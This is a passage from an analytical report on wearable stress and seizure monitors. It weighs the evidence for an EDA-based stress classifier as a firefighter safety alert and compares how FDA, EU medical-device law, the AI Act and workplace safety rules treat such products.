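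The paper has other inconsistencies. It gives the sample as 14 people, but the participant numbers it lists add up to 15. It describes comparing stress with the baseline phase only, but the published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are consistent with each other only if about 22% of windows were stressful. That share matches a broader comparison, with baseline, amusement and meditation combined.

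Suppose a fire service wants to use this system to warn an incident commander, the officer in charge at the scene, that someone inside a building may need help. The commander would radio that person and, if necessary, order them out. The hazards would include these:

- A firefighter is in trouble but no warning comes, and the commander has cut back on radio checks because of the monitor.
- The warning comes too late for a safe exit.
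- A false warning pulls someone out and leaves a colleague alone.
- After many false warnings, the commander ignores a true one.
- The strap loses contact, but the display still shows "calm".
- Two people swap straps, and the warning names the wrong one.

For example, the service might require the system to detect, within two minutes, 90% of the episodes in which an experienced instructor would have intervened. It might allow one false warning per incident, which is one per 20 hours of wear, or 1.2 per 24 hours, if ten firefighters work for two hours each. It might also require the display to report a lost signal within 30 seconds.

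Twenty hours contain about 2,400 windows, so if every positive window raised a warning, the classifier would need a specificity of about 99.96% to meet the false-warning limit. At the published 98.92%, the commander would get about 26 false warnings per incident. Requiring two positive windows in a row would still allow a warning after 90 seconds and would reduce the number of false warnings, but the published figures don't show by how much.

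| Claim the safety case needs | Published evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chest EDA changes under stress | The largest response in a window averaged 0.69 µS in the stress phase and 0.36 µS at baseline | Supported, for seated or standing students |
| The classifier works on new people | 98.62% accuracy on people left out of training | Partly supported, given the possible leaks |
| It detects 90% of firefighters who need help | None | No evidence |
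| It gives at most one false warning per 20 hours | 98.92% specificity in a laboratory | Not met if every positive window counts |
| It works in heat and during exertion | None, and the researchers expect more noise | No evidence |
| It reports a lost signal | The software looks for flat stretches, but the team didn't test a live alert | Very little evidence |
| It runs fast enough on a wearable | The classifiers took under 0.34 milliseconds per answer on a desktop-class processor | Promising, with tests on small devices still to come |
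| Commanders respond well to the warnings | None | No evidence |

The third row is the hardest to fix, because even perfect stress detection wouldn't be enough. Most people in a burning building are probably stressed, so an accurate detector might flag the whole crew as soon as they went in. The commander needs to know who can no longer cope, and WESAD has no labels for that. The system also converts its output into a stress score from 1 to 10, but Birkenmaier and colleagues don't report what probability of stress a score of 7 corresponds to or what a commander should do about it.

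The software would also have to change for live use. The pipeline uses each person's whole recording to set its limits for detecting artefacts, and that recording isn't complete until the incident is over. It also repairs short artefacts by drawing a straight line to the next clean reading, so a live version would have to wait for that reading or handle the gap differently.

A sensible next study would record firefighters during hot, strenuous exercises while instructors, who can't see the EDA, note when they would intervene. The exercises should include hard work without any emergency, because false warnings are most likely then. Birkenmaier and colleagues already propose adding an accelerometer and collecting data in training.

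### From a shadow trial to everyday use

In a shadow trial, the monitor runs during real work but nobody on duty sees its warnings. The crew keeps its usual safety checks, and researchers later compare the hidden warnings with what happened. This is a fairly safe way to count false warnings. Sixty hours without a false warning would support the limit of one per 20 hours at 95% confidence, provided the hours came from many people and incidents. Real emergencies would be too rare for the trial to measure sensitivity. The fire service would therefore still need staged exercises, including some with live warnings to see how commanders react.

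Paterson and colleagues distinguish between online and offline monitoring after a classifier is released. Online monitoring checks the classifier as it runs and switches to a fallback when the classifier no longer meets its requirements. For firefighters, the fallback could be a return to frequent radio checks. Offline monitoring examines whether the requirements themselves are still right. When doctors used an AI system to help diagnose prostate cancer, it turned out that the system could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The original hazard analysis had not included that possibility, so the team had to revise the analysis.

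The records should identify both the wearer and the device. If false warnings occur once per 20 hours on average, a strap that gives five in 20 hours deserves attention, because chance alone would produce that many only about 0.4% of the time. In a fleet of 200 straps, though, roughly one would reach that number by chance in any 20 hours of use. An easy check is to give the strap to someone else. If the new wearer also gets frequent false warnings, the hardware is probably at fault. If the original firefighter still gets them with a different strap, the classifier may be a poor fit for that person.

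Missed events are harder to find because they leave no alarm to investigate. For atrial fibrillation, the register recommends follow-up tests for some of the patients in whom the wristband found nothing. A fire service could review every collapse and early withdrawal, and a random sample of uneventful shifts. The health service guidance advises manufacturers and users to agree in advance on who does this monitoring and who handles changes, since the manufacturer won't always be on site.

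Any change to the product can invalidate part of the evidence. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of published systems, describes links between monitoring and certification that trigger a new safety evaluation when conditions change. For a wearable, the tests could depend on what has changed:

| Change | What may differ | Reasonable minimum test |
|---|---|---|
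| Electrodes or strap | Signal level and size of responses | Wear old and new versions together at rest, in heat and during exertion, then test on real or staged events |
| Firmware | Filtering, rounding or lost readings | Run stored raw signals through both versions, then check live recordings |
| Phone or radio | Delayed or lost alerts | Send test alarms from the places where people work |
| Model or threshold | Which people the system fails | Repeat the full verification and compare results person by person |

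Comparing the models person by person matters because a new model can have a better average and still fail someone who could rely on the old one. If the team compares several versions on the same people and keeps the best, it also needs to test that version on new people.

### Paperwork and confirmation bias

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*). The aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and the official review, led by Haddon-Cave, found it full of errors and "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

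MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the accident as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which people spend their time writing arguments that a system is safe instead of making it safe. But Haddon-Cave also concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if the team had prepared the safety case with proper skill and care. The accident is therefore stronger evidence against careless safety cases than against the method. It still counts somewhat against the method, because a thick, careless document can reassure people more than no document would.

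Ozturk's doctoral thesis on predicting heart attacks in people with type 2 diabetes is a counterexample. The safety case influenced how Ozturk handled rare outcomes and chose which models to combine. A safety case can influence such choices only if work on it starts before the design is finished.

Confirmation bias is harder to deal with. A team that sets out to show its product is safe will tend to look for evidence that agrees. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has made this criticism for years, and *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a case free of such bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs wouldn't suffer from it too. That is a fair question, but bias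 in other forms of approval doesn't make a biased safety case more reliable.

Hawkins addresses this by having the team look for reasons why the argument might be wrong after each step, and having independent reviewers later examine the whole case. Hawkins distinguishes between evidence that a claim is false and evidence that its support is weak. In the firefighter example, a recorded collapse without a warning would be direct evidence against the claim that the monitor detects people in trouble. The possible leaks are evidence of weak support, because they make the 98.62% figure less convincing without showing that the classifier is bad. An independent reviewer would probably have noticed that the paper describes the scaling in two different ways.

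It is still uncertain whether safety cases make systems safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support the method in *Safety Cases* but call the evidence for its value poor. They reject the objection that teams write safety cases only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They also take seriously the alternative of detailed, compulsory standards for each type of product. Such standards could work well for convulsive seizures, where experts agree on what happened and a regulator can set limits for missed seizures and false alarms. Setting them for stress or fatigue would be much harder, because a standard test needs a reference label that people agree on. Before a trial begins, a fire service considering a stress or fatigue monitor could at least write down which results would make it reject the system.

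## What do regulators require, and which products escape them?

A fire service can often buy a stress monitor that no regulator has checked for accuracy. Regulators base what a manufacturer has to prove mainly on the product's stated purpose. A wristband that measures skin conductance is a medical device if the company sells it to detect seizures, but usually a wellness product if it is sold to help people manage stress. If an employer buys it to warn of fatigue, it may count only as workplace equipment.

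### Seizure monitors in the United States

FDA puts seizure monitors that don't use EEG in Class II, the middle of its three risk classes, and they are available only on prescription. *Non-electroencephalogram (EEG) physiological signal based seizure monitoring system*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), lists the "special controls" that manufacturers must meet. They must describe the hardware and software in detail, including any proprietary algorithm, analyse the hazards, and provide training for users. They must also show that the materials are safe against the skin and that the device is electrically, thermally and mechanically safe.

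The most important control is clinical testing in the intended population and setting, with results that include sensitivity and the false alarm rate. The labelling for both doctors and carers must summarise this testing and explain how to set the alarm threshold. A family can therefore find out how often a seizure alarm failed in its trial, while buyers of stress trackers have no right to this information.

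The regulation sets no minimum for either figure. It doesn't include the limits that Empatica's hospital trial had to meet, such as fewer than two false alarms a day. It also doesn't mention testing on people outside the training data or freezing the algorithm before the test, although FDA's reviewers can ask for both. The reviewers also seem to interpret "intended setting" loosely, since EpiWatch, the Apple Watch app, was cleared for home use based on a study done only in hospital.

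In its description of this type of device, FDA adds that it doesn't predict seizures and isn't meant to be anyone's only monitor.

### Clearance by equivalence

Most Class II devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a filing in which the manufacturer compares its product with one already on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and the manufacturer must provide data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

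The first device of a type has no predicate, so FDA reviews it through a separate route called De Novo. According to Innolitics, the seizure monitor that took this route received its decision in February 2017. The monitor used a simple threshold to detect limb stiffening in adults at rest.

Later devices can differ considerably from their predicates. The EpiWatch filing on Innolitics lists Empatica's Embrace as the predicate, even though EpiWatch doesn't use EDA. EpiWatch's developers supported the comparison with their hospital study, whereas Empatica relied on bench tests alone when it moved EpiMonitor's electrodes.

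In its filing for that change, Empatica also told FDA that the predicate, an earlier version of EpiMonitor, had undergone a design-related recall. The public summary doesn't describe the fault, and a recall doesn't by itself stop a company from using a device as a predicate. Empatica rated the software a "moderate" concern, reasoning that a failure could cause minor injury. That rating is hard to reconcile with the risk of sudden death that leads many families to buy an alarm. It makes more sense if the alarm only supplements other supervision, as the official wording requires, but some families will rely on it more than that.

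Equivalence is useful because a new strap shouldn't always require another trial with 152 patients, and requiring one would encourage companies to keep selling old hardware. But if each wristband only has to match the one before it, small differences can add up, and the fifth version may be quite unlike the one doctors tested on real seizures.

### Changing the algorithm after clearance

A manufacturer that wants to keep improving its classifier can submit a plan asking FDA to approve some changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. FDA reviews the plan with the original filing, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without filing again for each one.

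A plan for a seizure wristband might allow yearly retraining on new home recordings if the new version passes a test on people whose data the company has never used. This is sensible as long as the test is good and compares the versions for each wearer as well as on average.

The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still a draft, issued in January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

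### Wellness products

FDA doesn't intend to examine low-risk products that make only general wellness claims, such as claims about relaxation, stress management, sleep or mental acuity. It revised this policy on 6 January 2026 in *General Wellness* (2026). According to the law firm Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026), the main change is that the policy now expressly covers wearables that estimate body measurements such as blood pressure and heart rate variability.

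These products must be non-invasive, and companies can't offer them to diagnose or manage a disease or to replace an authorised medical device. They also can't prompt a specific clinical action. They may suggest that the wearer see a health professional, provided they don't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or give ongoing alerts to manage a condition. An alarm for epileptic seizures clearly falls outside the policy. An alarm that tells a hot worker to take a break is harder to place, because resting in the shade isn't obviously a clinical action but preventing heatstroke is a medical purpose. FDA's examples all concern private individuals such as hikers, dieters and athletes, and none involves an employer.

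If a wellness product shows values that resemble clinical ones, such as blood pressure, the manufacturer has to validate them, though its own testing can be enough. This requirement doesn't seem to apply to a stress score from 1 to 100, because the score doesn't resemble any clinical value. A stress score may therefore need less evidence than a blood pressure reading, even though its scientific basis is weaker.

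FDA also defines "low risk" narrowly, by whether the product pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could cause harm without specific controls. FDA doesn't ask what happens if someone relies on a wrong reading. In an example about software that records exercise, FDA acknowledges inaccuracy as a risk but concludes that the technology doesn't endanger users if the product makes no claim about disease. That is reasonable for someone tracking their own workouts, but it would be a poor argument for a monitor used to decide when a firefighter leaves a building.

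FDA states that falling under the policy doesn't show that a product is safe or effective. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that Congress has removed wellness software from the definition of a medical device, while for wellness hardware FDA chooses not to enforce the rules. FDA could therefore reverse its policy on wristbands by itself, but it would need a new law from Congress to regulate a stress app that makes only wellness claims.

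### Skin tone and voluntary guidance

Pulse oximeters are an example of how manufacturers respond to voluntary guidance. Their readings can be too high in patients with darker skin, and in 2013 FDA recommended testing them on at least 10 people, at least two of them with dark skin. Sleep Review's *Few Manufacturers Test Pulse Oximeters* reports on a later analysis of FDA's clearance summaries. Of the summaries since 2016, 25% contained at least one of 17 terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the guidance. Some companies may have run tests that their summaries leave out, so the share that tested is probably higher, but 25% is still low for such an undemanding recommendation.

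FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), the proposed replacement, recommends at least 150 participants, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups, according to MedTech Dive. That means at least 38 people per group. By the calculation used earlier for fifteen people, an oximeter that gives acceptable readings for all 38 could still fail up to 8% of similar users. If only two people were tested, it could fail up to 78%.

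The new recommendations are still a draft, and Taylor lists finishing them as a second-tier priority for 2027. They also exclude wellness products and those for sport or aviation, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*. A climber or private pilot with dark skin could therefore buy an oximeter that nobody has tested on dark skin, even after the FDA finalises the draft.

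### Medical devices and AI in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also defines a medical device by the manufacturer's stated purpose. Products meant to diagnose, monitor, predict or treat a disease qualify, while software for lifestyle and well-being does not. Software that monitors the body for a medical purpose is normally in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. In both classes, a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities appoint, must assess the manufacturer before the device goes on sale.

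The manufacturer needs a clinical evaluation, which can use data from another device if the two are similar enough technically, biologically and clinically to count as equivalent. After launch, the manufacturer must keep collecting evidence and report serious incidents. The regulation applies to every kind of medical device, so it has no counterpart to the US rule that seizure monitors must report a false alarm rate.

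The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. A wearable can count as high-risk if it already needs an independent assessment under certain EU safety laws, which in the Act's 2024 text include the Medical Device Regulation. It can also count if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes emotion recognition and systems that monitor and evaluate how workers perform or behave.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and state each system's accuracy in its instructions. They must also test each system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. The Act defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation", but doesn't explicitly require that the people tested be absent from the training data. For many Annex III uses, including worker monitoring, the provider carries out the conformity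 assessment itself.

Few of these duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products under other EU safety laws is now August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Medical devices may face lighter duties, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk requirements don't apply directly.

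### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has barred companies from selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces or schools, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban matters a great deal for stress monitors. The Commission's guidelines, published the same month, limit it to systems that use biometric data, which can include signals from the body. The Act makes no exception for workers who consent. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, puts the maximum fine for prohibited practices at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

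The Act's preamble classes fatigue and pain as physical states rather than emotions, so emotion recognition doesn't include, for example, systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. The guidelines are stricter about stress. Under them, the safety exception covers the protection of life and health, but not general monitoring of stress at work. They also rule out systems to detect burnout or depression in employees.

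| System in an EU workplace | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Fatigue alarm for train drivers | Outside the ban |
| Stress-based warning that a firefighter may need rescue | Probably within the safety exception, and high-risk from December 2027 |
| Weekly stress chart for managers | Banned |
| Wristband that looks for signs of burnout | Banned |
| Seizure alarm that an employee wears at work | Outside the ban, and a medical device |

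The second row is the least certain, because the Commission hasn't ruled on such a product. A fire service would have the strongest case if the system only warned of immediate danger and kept no stress history for managers.

This distinction between fatigue and stress is clearer in law than in the signals. The student pilots' rise in EDA could have come from fatigue, stress or heat. A company could sell nearly the same classifier legally as a fatigue monitor or illegally as a stress monitor. Regulators would then have to look at how the company trained the system and how the employer uses the output, because they couldn't learn much from the product's name.

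### Who checks a wearable sold to employers?

Wearables that monitor heat strain, stress or fatigue usually don't need an independent check that they work unless their makers sell them as medical devices. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration doesn't approve or certify products. It can hold employers responsible for serious hazards, but their duty to protect workers doesn't set an accuracy standard for wristbands.

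European employers have to assess risks and provide suitable equipment. A wristband with an ordinary wireless sensor will carry a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU product law, but for such a device the mark mostly concerns radio and electrical safety. Protective equipment such as a firefighter's coat needs independent testing. If the coat has a built-in sensor, those tests would mainly show that it still protects against heat and flame, and might not cover the accuracy of a "stressed" label. In December 2027, the AI Act will add some duties for systems that evaluate workers, though companies will largely assess their own compliance.

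Buyers therefore have to assess these products themselves. Nordqvist (2026), in *Workplace wearables*, summarises advice from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which tells employers to check whether a fatigue monitor is valid, reliable, usable and suited to the workplace. This is good advice, but a small building firm can't run a validation study and may not know what evidence to ask for. The European safety agency says monitoring should complement existing precautions, so an employer with a heat alarm still has to control the heat.

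Nordqvist reports that the UK data protection regulator expects health monitoring to be necessary and proportionate, and considers consent rarely appropriate at work because employees may not feel free to refuse. Inaccurate monitoring should be hard to justify as necessary if the data doesn't help protect anyone. But the regulator doesn't test devices, and its guidance is under review.

Firefighters already have a body-worn alarm, the personal alert safety system (PASS), which sounds loudly when its wearer stops moving for about 30 seconds so that colleagues can find them. Standards from the US National Fire Protection Association require independent certification, including tests of whether the alarm still works after heat, water and rough handling. Testers can easily agree on whether a device has been still for 30 seconds, but not on whether a firefighter can no longer cope.

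Work on newer equipment is at an early stage. Occupational Health & Safety's *Firefighter Health and Safety Technology Guide Research Collaboration* (2026) reports that international working groups will meet monthly from 2026 to 2028. One group will assess the performance of AI detection tools and smart protective gear, and develop approaches to human supervision. Its findings could inform a future standard, but a fire service that buys a stress monitor today has no standard to cite in its contract.

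### Do workplace wearables prevent accidents?

Mendes, Terradillos and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Technologies in Occupational Safety and Health*, searched two large research databases and narrowed 742 records to 60 studies. These covered motion sensors, body sensors, smart protective equipment and exoskeletons, which are frames that support the body during heavy work. Reported accuracy was high for detecting problems such as bad posture, fatigue and falls. Several studies of exoskeletons and smart clothing also found less muscle effort or heat load.

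The evidence was too weak to show consistently that wearables produce a direct and lasting reduction in accidents. Most evaluations were short or took place in laboratories, and the studies differed too much to pool their results. Mendes and colleagues also describe how wearables could make work more dangerous. Too many alerts can distract people from their surroundings, workers may rely on the system too much, and some devices restrict movement or affect balance.

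The review rated most studies as good quality, but its seven criteria mainly cover clear aims, suitable methods and a discussion of limitations, so a careful laboratory study can score well without measuring accidents. The team couldn't access eleven potentially relevant papers and searched only for work in English, so it may have missed useful trials. The review doesn't establish whether wearables prevent accidents, and it covers too many kinds of device to answer that question for any one of them.

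A good trial would have to be large. Suppose 3 in 100 workers are injured each year and a wearable would prevent a quarter of those injuries. By the formula used earlier for deaths from epilepsy, each group would need about 7,300 worker-years for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large construction or logistics company could manage this in a year, but a start-up selling fatigue wristbands couldn't, and it has little reason to try without a rule that requires such evidence. The trial would need more people if it assigned whole sites to use the device, because workers at one site share many of the same risks.

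### The routes compared

| Route | Evidence before sale | Testing on people outside the training data | Monitoring after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| US seizure monitor | Special controls and equivalence to an earlier device | Clinical testing required, but separate people not spelled out | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions |
| US wellness wearable | None that FDA reviews | None required | None that FDA enforces |
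| EU medical device, class IIa or above | Clinical evaluation and a notified body's assessment | Not spelled out | Continued evidence-gathering and reports of serious incidents |
| EU high-risk AI system, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Risk management, documentation and testing, often self-assessed | "Independent evaluation", but separate people not spelled out | Monitoring plan and reports of serious incidents |
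| Workplace wearable with no medical claim, outside the AI Act's high-risk list | Usually only electrical and radio safety | None required | The employer's general safety duties |

None of these routes expressly requires the subject-independent test that researchers treat as a minimum. The FDA and notified bodies can insist on it when they review a device, so the omission matters most when a company assesses its own product or nobody does.

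### Lighter or stricter rules?

Supporters of lighter rules can point out that most wearables do little harm when they are wrong. If every stress score needed a clinical trial, many people would lose a product they like and few would be safer. Chen (2026), in *FDA General Wellness Policy for Wearables*, reports that FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the January revision as helping the agency "get out of the way". But FDA hasn't gone as far as some companies would like. In April it rejected a petition to exempt certain software products from part of the 510(k) process, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*.

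The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Europe's AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes only gave more time. Mills cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in added compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. Spread over 10,000 wristbands, that is about €2 to €4 each. For a small company making 200 straps for one fire service, it is about €120 to €200 each, which could stop the project. Delays also leave families who are waiting for a better seizure alarm without its protection.

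The case for stricter rules rests on what companies do when testing is optional. Most oximeter makers appear to have ignored a request to include two people with dark skin in their tests. Makers of stress trackers face even less pressure to test, and buyers are unlikely to notice the events a tracker misses. Employees are worse off than consumers because they may have to wear a device someone else chose, and they are the ones hurt if it fails.

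Both arguments can be right about different products. A stress diary needs little regulation as long as nobody depends on it. Any wearable sold to warn of danger could reasonably face the disclosure rule that already applies to seizure monitors, whatever the company calls the condition the device detects. The company would have to publish the device's sensitivity and false alarm rate in the intended users and setting. That would cost far less than a trial to test whether the device reduces accidents, and a company without these figures would have to say so before an employer bought the device.
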